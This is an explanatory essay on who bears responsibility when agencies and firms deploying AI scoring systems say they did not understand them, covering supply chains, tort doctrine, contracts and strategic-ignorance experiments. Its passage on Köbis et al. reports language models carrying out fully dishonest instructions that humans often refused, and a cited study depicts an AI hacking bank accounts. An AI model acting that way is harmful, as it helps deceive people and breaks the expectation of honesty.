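# Who Is Responsible When a Deployer Says It Did Not Understand the AI System

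## Who answers for an AI system, and what denying understanding means

Government agencies, employers, landlords and insurers use AI systems to score and sort people, and they often buy them from outside firms. When a system harms someone, the buyer may reply that it never understood how the system worked. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, reported that many US state governments had given this reply in court, and summarized their general position as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand." The wording is the scholars' own, and they don't attribute it to any particular official.

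When a party says it did not understand an AI system, that alone does not settle whether it is responsible. Settling that also requires a rule connecting what a party knows to what it owes. Several such rules exist, and they conflict. Which one matters depends on who is speaking, what that party means by "responsible", and why it did not understand.

### A county buys a score

In a hypothetical case, a county has to decide how many hours of home care each disabled applicant will get. It buys a product that turns a caseworker's answers into a score and suggests hours based on that score. The software company that sold the product licensed the model inside it from an AI laboratory, added the county's eligibility rules and a screen for caseworkers, and tested the result on records from another state. One applicant's score is far too low, and she loses her evening carer.

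The laboratory is the developer, the organisation that builds the model or core algorithm. The software company is the integrator, which fits a developer's model into a working product or service for a customer. The county is the deployer because it uses the product on people. A vendor is whoever sells the system to the deployer. Here that is the integrator, but a developer that sells directly is also a vendor.

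Other writers use the same words differently, which causes confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company in the middle the "deployer" and would call the county a "user". The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Legislation often has no separate word for the middle company. Virginia's legislature tried to add one in 2025. *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* (Waller and Austin) explains that the draft bills created a category for anyone who "knowingly integrates" an AI system into a software application and puts the application on the market. The Governor of Virginia then vetoed the private-sector bill as burdensome (*Governor's Veto*). Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers public benefits as well as jobs, housing and insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the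 law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes what developers must give to deployers.

The middle company, the integrator, deserves its own name because its knowledge differs from the developer's and the user's. Reed and colleagues describe developers as knowing their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. Users such as the county know how they will use the model but not its limitations. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs.

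### What "responsible" covers

An official who says that the county is not responsible for the score could be denying any of three things.

The official might mean oversight responsibility, the duty to check what a system does, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. Someone should be comparing scores with the applicants themselves, and someone needs the authority to switch the product off. Or the official might mean the obligation to pay for harm, since the applicant has gone months without care and has perhaps been paying a neighbour to come in. Finally, the official might mean the practical ability, rather than an obligation, to explain and repair, which belongs to whoever can say why the score came out low and fix the cause.

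One party may not hold all of these. The county may have the duty to oversee, the integrator may have agreed by contract to cover the losses, and only the developer can fix a fault deep in the model.

Disabled residents in Arkansas won a court order against an algorithm that had cut their home care, but they had sued only the state agency. According to Crawford and Schultz, the agency knew very little about how contractors had written the code, where the mistakes were or how to fix them, and a court cannot order a company to make repairs if it isn't a party to the case. This is one reason they want courts to treat some vendors as state actors, private parties that must answer constitutional claims as the government does.

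When an agency cannot explain a system, the vendor may not be able to either. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) report that agency officials in the Arkansas litigation admitted they did not know how the system worked, and that the people who wrote the algorithm and the software vendors were also "unable, or unwilling" to explain it. Calo and Citron rely on trial transcripts and an interview with a lawyer who represented the residents, so their account leans towards one side's view of the case. Still, it describes a system that was already in use on people and that possibly nobody could explain.

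The state governments argue that they lacked the ability to understand the AI system, so they had no duty, owe nothing, or both. These claims need separate treatment because the law separates them.

### Owing a duty and owing money

A person who wants compensation for an injury usually sues in tort, the branch of private law that deals with wrongs between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) describes an influential view on which tort law imposes two kinds of duty. First-order duties govern conduct, such as the duties not to assault people or injure them by careless driving. A party that breaches a first-order duty and causes a loss has a second-order duty to repair that loss.

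Different layers of responsibility can fall on different parties because one party may pay another's debt. An insurer can pay for a driver's crash, though nobody can serve another person's prison sentence. For example, the integrator might have given the county an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the county's losses. The integrator would then cover the applicant's claim, but the county would still have failed to check.

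A party can also fail in its duty and owe nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an American negligence claim generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. If a county never checks the scores its AI product gives applicants, and the scores all turn out to be right, the county has neglected its oversight but owes the applicants nothing because the neglect harmed no one.

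Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. In the usual example, a driver who takes reasonable care and hits someone anyway is not liable. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so a sincere effort that falls short of it is no defence. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates this with a farmer who was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. His well-meant attempt to reduce the danger increased it, and his neighbours' cottages burned. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable.

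Strict liability does not depend on what the defendant knew or how careful it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of blasting with dynamite. The blaster has a duty not to injure by blasting, and breaches it whenever the explosion causes the relevant kind of harm, whatever precautions the blaster took. A defendant can defeat a negligence claim, but not a strict liability claim, by showing that it acted reasonably.

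Economists who study tort law consider a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the injury it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that injury. On this view, negligence law requires a defendant to spend $90 to avert an expected loss of $100, but not to spend $110. A defendant under strict liability would also spend the $90, since that is less than it would expect to pay for the injury. The two rules therefore differ mainly over losses that are too expensive to prevent, which fall on the victim under negligence and on the injurer under strict liability. Critics of the economic approach object that it treats a loss to somebody else as if it were one's own. On their view, a county might have to take more care to protect an applicant than to protect its own budget.

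### Three ways of not knowing

Under a negligence rule, a party's liability can depend heavily on why it was ignorant. "We don't understand it" covers at least three situations.

The county may not have looked at the information available to it. Perhaps the integrator's manual gives the product's error rates for people with cerebral palsy, but nobody at the county opened it. Perhaps nobody spent the afternoon it would have taken to compare last year's hours with this year's.

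Or the county may have tried to find out and failed. Reed and colleagues give three reasons a user at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way one supplier's component interacts with another's, and appear only once the product is in use. In the last two cases, even a frank supplier would have had nothing to tell the county.

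The county may instead have deliberately avoided finding out. Its lawyers might, for example, advise against an audit because a written list of errors would oblige the county to act on them. Reed and colleagues see a similar incentive in regulation generally. A firm that monitors lightly can credibly plead ignorance, but rigorous monitoring would remove that defense and oblige the firm to intervene. They expect regulated firms to prefer ignorance when knowledge would come too late to prevent a harm but early enough to prove fault. Their argument rests on incentives, not on a count of firms that have behaved this way, and firms with reputations to protect also have reasons to monitor.

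People often call the result plausible deniability, meaning that a party can credibly say it did not know, whether or not it arranged not to know. The term applies equally to a county that didn't bother to find out, one that was refused answers, and one that schemed to stay ignorant, so it is useful to a defendant but not much help to anyone trying to tell the three apart.

It is hard to tell whether a deployer's failure to understand its system comes from bad luck, carelessness or design. A county that cannot inspect its product in the third year of a contract may have given up the right to inspect it when it signed. The cause depends on what its negotiators were thinking at the time, and few negotiators write that down. Calo and Citron's description of the Arkansas vendors as "unable, or unwilling" leaves the same doubt.

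Ordinary people may not readily excuse ignorance that comes from a failure to look. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to judge a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. In one version, the developer had run safety tests, learned that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants' ratings of how far the developer had caused the harm, and how much blame it deserved, did not differ significantly between the two. But the user's role also differed. The user told the system to hack the accounts in the version with the ignored tests, and merely asked it to make money in the other. The user's guilt in the first version may have reduced the blame placed on the developer. The lack of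 a significant difference also does not establish that the ratings were equal. At most, the study suggests that skipping the tests did little to reduce the developer's blame.

### Where responsibility can end up

A deployer's claim that it did not understand an AI system can leave responsibility where it was, shift it to another party, spread it across several, or make it disappear, so that nobody owes anything or nobody pays. The outcome can differ for oversight, payment and the ability to repair.

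The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument. In its view, an organisation takes on regulatory responsibility by deploying such a system and using its output.

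People typically hold the operator responsible for what an ordinary machine does, and sometimes the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this practice and raises the concern that autonomous AI agents may have no human operator, so responsibility for them could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

Responsibility for an AI system shifts only if another party takes on the duty or pays for the harm. Otherwise it disappears, though the two outcomes are easy to confuse. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a complete defence to a basic claim of housing discrimination for defendants that had used an industry-standard algorithmic model. Crawford and Schultz feared that housing companies would escape liability by blaming the AI. Blocking a tenant's claim against a landlord does not by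 itself give the tenant a claim against the company that made the model.

Blame can be lost in a similar way when people assign it to the software, because an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans stories of harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault as jurors would. About 36 per cent assigned some of it to the AI system. When the researchers explained that the system could not bear fault and asked for a new division, some of the blame moved to the victim or to the person who had used the AI in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant answers, depending heavily on how the movement is calculated. Where the blame moves still matters, because a victim's share of fault reduces what the victim can recover, and under contributory negligence any share reduces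 it to nothing.

When several parties share liability, the amount a victim collects can depend on how the law divides it. Nguyen and colleagues imagine an injury worth $100,000, with the victim 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poorer defendant 98 per cent. The victim is entitled to $99,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own portion, so if the poorer defendant has no money, the victim collects $1,000 and loses the other $98,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from the rich defendant. That defendant can then seek contribution, the right to recover a share from others who are also liable, but this is of little use against someone with no money. Some states compromise by applying the joint rule only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, commonly 50 or 51 per cent.

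According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault in discrimination claims over decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The developer is liable only where the deployer used the system as intended, and the law adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law provides. It also voids any contract term that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of such a system, so a deployer cannot use a contract to shift that liability to its vendor.

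## How each party comes not to know

The county that bought the home-care score can see how many hours the product suggested for each applicant. Other companies hold the product's error rates and the records of how the laboratory trained the model, and no one has recorded some of what the county would need to know. The county's ignorance comes partly from how the AI industry divides its work and partly from a contract the county agreed to.

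### Beyond the next contract

Companies that sell AI over the internet usually run the model on their own computers. The customer sends in data, gets back an answer and pays per request. Cobbe, Veale and Singh explained in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) how this arrangement separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of its use. The customer typically has no access to the model, and the provider makes few checks on who its customers are or what they intend. Often nobody has both kinds of knowledge needed for a proper risk assessment.

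Cobbe and colleagues called the limit of what a party can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. In one of their examples, universities bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If software like that recognises some students' faces badly, the fault may lie in a model the university never chose, made by a company it has no contract with.

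Cobbe and colleagues based this argument on how the services work, not on a survey of what each company knew. They thought the horizon could change. Providers could ask who their customers are, as banks do, though that would reveal only a step or two of the chain.

Researchers have since tried to map the supply chain from public documents. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 providers of large AI models and ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents, including news stories, press releases and company blogs. The researchers used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After they dropped rarely mentioned names and unclear relationships, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties remained. They count a tie again in each month it appears,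 so the number of separate relationships is smaller. They also checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every detail they checked, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could not be checked.

The map suggests that parties are sometimes unaware of their indirect suppliers because they haven't looked. For instance, it shows that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, a two-step connection that anyone could have pieced together from public pages. But a county's deal with a small software company is much less likely to make the news, and about 80 per cent of the ties appeared in only one document in a given month. The map also covers only who deals with whom, so a county that traced its product back to the laboratory would still have to ask the laboratory about error rates.

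The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80 per cent of the ties, and about 85 per cent of those involving AI models. Some of that concentration comes from the method, because the search began with large model providers. If these figures are roughly right, many deployers depend on the same few developers, and a fault in one model could affect many of them without any of them knowing they share it.

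### Faults that appear only in combination

Even a buyer who could question every supplier might not learn of a fault that arises from how the suppliers' work combines. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Once one company has retrained another's model on new data, nobody can easily separate what each contributed, as a mechanic could by taking a faulty part out of a machine and testing it. If the two companies' data overlap and neither knows it, the finished model may be overconfident about the people who appear in both datasets.

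Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also worked out what happens to explanations as they pass along a chain of companies. An employer, for example, may have to tell an applicant why its hiring tool rejected her. The tool uses a candidate score from a second company, which relies on text extracted by a third, which relies on a scanner made by a fourth. Each company can explain its own stage by estimating how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. The company at the end multiplies these estimates together, using the chain rule from calculus, to explain the whole system.

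Every estimate is a little wrong, because each company makes it from a limited number of trial inputs. For a chain of *d* stages, under some simplifying assumptions, the theorem says that

final error ≤ C^(d−1) × first error + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)).

"Error" is the average squared distance between an estimated explanation and the true one, and the "first error" is that of the model furthest upstream. C and K are constants that depend on how sensitive each stage is to its inputs and how noisy its explanation is. If C is 2 and there are four stages, the first error can grow eightfold, and the later stages can add up to 7K. If C is below 1, the first error shrinks at each stage, so a long chain is not always bad.

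The researchers then simulated such chains with small neural networks and artificial data. They ran 50 trials of 100 inputs and compared the passed-along explanation with one computed from the whole system. The two explanations diverged more as chains grew longer or drew on more suppliers at each stage. To change a decision, a person following the passed-along explanation also had to change more about herself than one following the direct explanation. The networks were not real hiring tools, so we cannot tell from the simulation how misleading a real employer's explanations are.

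The obstacle in this model is largely cost. The last company in the chain could build a better explanation by querying the upstream AI models itself, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each one. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues assume that the company would not pay for these queries unless it had to.

Long supply chains give a deployer a fairly good reason for not knowing why a product fails, but a much weaker reason for not knowing that it fails, because a deployer can notice that something is wrong without an explanation. The county may be unable to say why a score came out low, but it can still see that applicants whose health has not changed are losing their hours.

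### Changes nobody announces

A deployer that tested a product thoroughly before buying it may be using a different product a year later, because providers update their models regularly. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers may not see the change or have the means to reassess the system.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) trace one such change through a hypothetical hospital case. They sort the participants in AI supply chains by role and power and examine what each could do about a harm, a method called stakeholder analysis, but they take no measurements. In their case, one company's software transcribes doctors' speech into patients' electronic records, and a second company's model uses those records to estimate who is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that works better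 overall but mishears a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. As a result, the sepsis model receives faulty records, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals decide not to renew their contracts for the sepsis model.

The speech company may not know that the sepsis company exists. The sepsis company sees its product getting worse, though it has changed nothing. The hospitals might replace the sepsis model, but if the new one reads the same records, the problem will remain. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues think that the company running the electronic records is well placed to notice, since everything passes through its system, but it would need a reason to look and the right tools. A single firm that owned all the software could trace the fault more easily, but it could also more easily conceal it or blame the hospital for using the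 software badly.

The story is plausible, and something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded millions of air travellers. That failure was obvious within hours, whereas a small rise in misheard words might go unnoticed for months.

AI is sometimes added to a system unannounced, so an agency may be using it on people without ever having decided to buy it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that institutions buy from vendors to identify struggling students, reports that AI features can enter existing systems through subscriptions, donations and purchases too small to trigger a review.

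### The terms of the contract

In other cases the vendor knows the answer but won't give it. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a review of state contracts for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reported that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep details of their systems private. In Houston, the school district could not check its own teachers' scores because the vendor kept the algorithm secret. But trade secret law does not stop a vendor from telling its own customer something in confidence. Whether the county can inspect the product depends a good deal on whether it asked for that before signing.

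Several common contract terms give the vendor less reason to look for faults. Under a warranty disclaimer, the vendor supplies the product "as is" and promises nothing about its accuracy. The county then has no promised error rate to test the product against, and the vendor has no contractual reason to measure the actual rate.

A liability cap can give a vendor a financial reason not to look for faults. Suppose the county pays the integrator $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees. A test costing $300,000 would reveal a fault that is going to cause $3 million of losses. The test is worth running, but if the integrator expects to pay only what the contract requires, it will save money by not running it. The cap normally binds only the county, so an applicant who did not sign the contract may still be able to sue the integrator.

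The contract may also require the county to indemnify the integrator against claims arising from the county's use of the product. If the county can afford to honour that promise, the integrator has little financial reason to ask how the product is working. The county now bears the losses, which gives it a reason to be careful and to investigate, but it has the least access to the system of any party.

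Cobbe and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed in the 1990s that software sellers claimed strong property rights in their programs while denying accountability for what the programs did. Those sellers mostly shipped disks and had limited control over a program once a customer owned a copy. Today's AI providers disclaim responsibility in much the same way, but they run the model themselves and reserve the right to change or withdraw it at will.

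Few provisions in a sample of state AI contracts gave the government a right to inspect what it bought. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard boilerplate, a category in which the paper includes indemnities, made up 77 per cent. Provisions on transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 per cent, cybersecurity 3.0 per cent, and fairness and accountability 2.4 per cent.

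Those percentages are less damning than they look, because a contract needs only one good audit clause, however long it is. The 5.3 per cent works out at about 200 transparency provisions, or nearly one per contract. Fairness and accountability provisions come to about 90, or fewer than one for every two contracts. Some contracts may have several and others none. The percentages don't show how many have none, or whether a clause lets the state examine anything useful.

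Fergusson collected 621 state AI contracts through public records requests and contracting databases. Michigan's original contract for its unemployment fraud system gave the state the right to carry out, at its own expense, "an on-site audit of Contractor's data privacy and information security program." An auditor could have used that right to check whether claimants' records were secure, but not whether the system's accusations of fraud were true, and tens of thousands of them were false.

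Michigan later replaced the system with one from the consulting firm Deloitte, whose contract requires it to deposit its source code with an independent escrow agent. If the state asks and pays, the agent "may at any time verify" the code and compare it with the software in use. Fergusson presents this as a step towards better auditing. Kim and Kesari count the same contract among those with no meaningful provision for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Their view seems closer to the truth. The code would help an investigator who already suspected a problem, but to find out how often a system wrongly accuses people, someone has to compare its accusations with the facts of real cases. The clause Fergusson quotes doesn't require anyone to do that.

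The District of Columbia's housing authority had even less to inspect. Its contract with RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, set a price for each search, such as $18 for a national criminal record check and $1 for a rental payment history. The authority bought reports and never had direct access to the process that produced them. Fergusson writes that it would have no easy way to investigate if the reports were faulty. Arizona, by contrast, required Accenture, the contractor for its benefits system, to run the software in the state's own cloud account and to support the training of state staff. That arrangement doesn't guarantee that anyone at the state understands the system, but it makes it harder for the state to say that it had no chance to understand it.

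Bad terms can spread through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join without bargaining again. Kim and Kesari found that more than four-fifths of the contracts in Fergusson's collection came through a single cooperative programme and the average contract ran for seven years. If the lead state forgets to ask for an audit right, dozens of governments may go without one for most of a decade.

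Even where a contract gives an agency the right to audit, technical complexity and restricted access often make real oversight unworkable, according to earlier research cited in *Fairness Theatre*. Fergusson's explanation for weak contract terms is that many agencies lack the expertise to challenge them. So a missing audit clause is poor evidence that an agency wanted to stay ignorant.

### Preferring not to know

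Some agencies may prefer not to know, like the imagined county whose lawyers advised against an audit. The best-known experiments on this kind of behaviour test individuals playing for small sums, and none of those described here tested an agency or a firm. Organisations have lawyers and auditors who might make them more careful than a laboratory volunteer, but they also have more people to blame.

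In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 per cent chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the stranger's payoffs from a second group. These participants still knew their own payoffs, but there was an even chance that the stranger's amounts had been swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both of them. They could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. About 44 per cent did not click. Where the original amounts applied, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

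The groups were small, with 32 people making choices in the hidden version, but later work found a similar pattern. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues pooled 22 articles covering more than 6,500 participants. On average, 40 per cent avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

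Laziness may explain part of this. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied what participants had to do to stay ignorant. When they had to click to learn the stranger's payoffs, 45 per cent stayed ignorant, compared with 25 per cent when they had to click either way and 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid knowing. If officials behave similarly, a contract that requires the vendor to send an error report every quarter could keep far more of them informed than one that lets the county request a report.

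Delegating a decision can also deflect blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the first player made the unfair choice himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated and the second player made that choice, the second player received most of it. First players also delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that they expected delegating to protect them from it.

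In that experiment the second player could have chosen fairly. In Oexl and Grossman (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, the second player could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The first player still escaped some of the punishment, and the second player was punished more than if the first had chosen directly. A caseworker who must apply a score she cannot change is in a position rather like the second player's. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), *Hiding Behind Machines*, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

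People may also act less honestly when they delegate to AI, particularly if they don't have to spell out what they want. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In many of the studies, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Among those who only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12 to 16 per cent asked for honest reports.

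Participants using the dial never had to tell the machine to lie. A public agency that asks a vendor for software to "reduce overpayments", without saying how, may be giving a similarly convenient instruction. The comparison is limited because the participants kept the money they gained by cheating, and most officials would not. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model, and they did not consistently ask the model for more cheating. But the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, which human agents often refused. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

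## When ignorance is a legal excuse and when it is not

Not understanding its AI system can help a deployer in court, depending on how much knowledge the claimant has to prove. Some claims fail unless the deployer actually knew the damaging fact, while others can succeed regardless of what it knew.

| Knowledge the claimant must prove | Typical claim | What "we did not understand it" achieves |
|---|---|---|
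| Actual knowledge | Deceit | Defeats the claim if it is true |
| Wilful blindness, which courts accept in place of actual knowledge | Claims and crimes that require knowledge | Defeats the claim unless the deployer deliberately avoided the truth |
| Constructive knowledge | Negligence | Helps only if a reasonable deployer would not have known either |
| None | Strict liability, discriminatory effects in housing | Makes no difference to liability |

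A deployer may not know how its system works, or may not know that the system is producing wrong results. Legal rules about knowledge usually concern whether the deployer knew about the results.

### Actual knowledge and wilful blindness

Deceit is the tort of misleading someone who then acts on the falsehood. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered how deceit applies to chatbots in a legal statement on unintended harm from AI. According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, a human must have known or believed the chatbot's claim was false, or been reckless about its truth, and must have intended people to act on it. Nobody needs to have read the particular message, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the chatbot's objectives or deployment. A company that honestly had no idea its chatbot was misleading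 customers therefore has a good answer to a deceit claim.

A deployer can't plead ignorance if it knew its messages were false but didn't know why. Suppose a county's own nurses report that its home-care scores are inaccurate, and the county still assures applicants that the scores are accurate. It knows the assurance is false, even if nobody there can read the code. Claimants rarely have a confession to rely on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of a bill on AI and liability (*AB 316*, 2025) that claimants often prove intent from a defendant's conduct and what it presumably knew.

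If only actual knowledge counted, defendants could protect themselves by taking care not to learn anything. Courts therefore treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The leading American definition comes from a patent dispute about deep fryers, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found no problem. The US Supreme Court held the manufacturer wilfully blind and set a two-part test:

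1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Both parts are hard to satisfy. The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk as enough to hold the manufacturer liable. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it required neither belief in a high probability nor an active effort to stay ignorant.

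The county's director is wilfully blind if complaints have convinced her that most scores for people with cerebral palsy are too low and she cancels a review so that nobody will put this in writing. A director who never thought about the scores is not wilfully blind, and one who thought errors were possible but didn't look into them probably isn't either.

By this test, most of the people who chose ignorance in the "moral wiggle room" experiments were not wilfully blind. They faced even odds that the selfish choice would hurt the stranger, which is not a high probability, and they stayed ignorant by not clicking a button. Hardly any of Grossman's participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to do so. If organisations behave at all similarly, the doctrine will not cover most cases in which a deployer benefits from not knowing. *Global-Tech* was a patent case that borrowed its test from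 criminal law, and courts may define wilful blindness differently for other claims.

### Liability whatever the deployer knew

At the other end of the table, the deployer's knowledge does not affect whether it is liable. Few claims over AI in England work this way. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that, without negligence or deliberate fault, those who develop or use AI are generally not liable to people they have no contract with. An exception applies when AI built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, kills or injures someone or damages private property. Even then, some product laws excuse a producer if nobody could have known of the risk.

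Hospitals may be another exception. The Taskforce thinks an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek contribution from the tool's developer.

### When not looking is the breach

A claimant in negligence can rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what the deployer should have known, so she does not have to prove what the deployer actually knew. She must still prove duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable loss.

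Failing to understand a tool rarely removes the duty. In the Taskforce's example, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether she reads the scan by eye or with the help of AI. Ignorance is more likely to be an excuse further up the supply chain. The company that made the scan-reading application may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by the radiologist and cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee, and a model with thousands of possible uses has many unforeseeable ones. Liability is therefore more likely to fall on integrators and deployers. A&O Shearman calls these companies the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass the loss back to the developer by contract.

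The type of loss also matters, because courts recognise a duty not to injure people physically much more readily than a duty not to cause them purely financial or emotional harm. An applicant who fell at home without her evening carer would therefore have an easier claim than one who paid a neighbour to come in. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that American courts should extend the duty to cases where a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind today's chatbots, causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

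A deployer that owes a duty breaches it by failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the economic account of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. A party should take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

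Suppose the county could pay nurses $40,000 to reassess 200 randomly chosen applicants and compare the results with the product's scores. Suppose also that one such product in ten has a widespread fault, which would cost applicants $2 million before anyone noticed it without the audit. The expected loss is $200,000. If the audit would catch four in five of these faults early enough to prevent the harm, it would avert $160,000 of that loss, four times its cost. A county that skips the audit has failed to take reasonable care. The audit would be worth paying for as long as more than one product in forty had the fault.

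The county can't defend itself by saying it believed the product was reliable. P is the probability a reasonable county would have estimated from the information it ought to have gathered. A county that has gathered no information has no basis for setting P near zero.

If the only useful check requires the vendor's records and the vendor wants $500,000 for them, it would be reasonable for the county to refuse to pay. But the applicant's lawyers could argue that the county should have negotiated a right to those records before it signed the contract, which might have taken only an extra hour. If the county was careless in not doing so, its later inability to check the system results from that carelessness.

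Courts seldom have numbers like these. Nobody knows P for most AI products, and judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. The formula still helps explain why ignorance can be a breach, because learning about the system is a precaution that carries a burden, like any other.

In an earlier case of Hand's, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs each lost a barge of coal in a gale off New Jersey. The captains did not know the gale was coming because neither tug had a working radio, so they missed the forecasts that would have sent them into port. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible device. A county that never compares scores with applicants is in much the same position as the tug owner, and showing that neighbouring counties don't compare them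 either would not help it much.

The Taskforce takes a similar view of professionals who use AI. It considers that failing to do due diligence on a system, particularly a new one or one from an untested provider, is likely to be a breach, and that failing to oversee its outputs is likely to be negligent. It also expects anyone who uses AI to provide services to others to understand it sufficiently, so for them, saying "we did not understand it" comes close to admitting the breach. How much understanding is sufficient depends on the work. The Taskforce's statement is a prediction of what English judges would decide and does not bind them.

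Taking more care can occasionally increase a company's risk of liability. The Taskforce suggests that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising because it seems to penalise companies for addressing risks. The firm expects the effect to be small, because withholding an update makes an injury more likely and could itself be a breach.

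### Whether looking would have helped

A careless deployer is not liable if care would have made no difference. Suppose the fault in the county's product affects only ten of its 5,000 applicants, all with the same rare condition. A random sample of 200 would have had about a one in three chance of including any of them. The county should still have run the audit, because it could not have known that the fault was so rare. But an applicant must normally show that the audit would more likely than not have kept her from losing hours. A one in three chance is not enough, so the county owes her nothing.

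If the county kept no log of what the product recommended, the applicant may be unable to prove that the product caused the cut in her care. The Taskforce thinks English courts could draw inferences in the claimant's favour, or treat her evidence more generously, where the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. Experts might also rerun the system with different inputs to see how its output changes.

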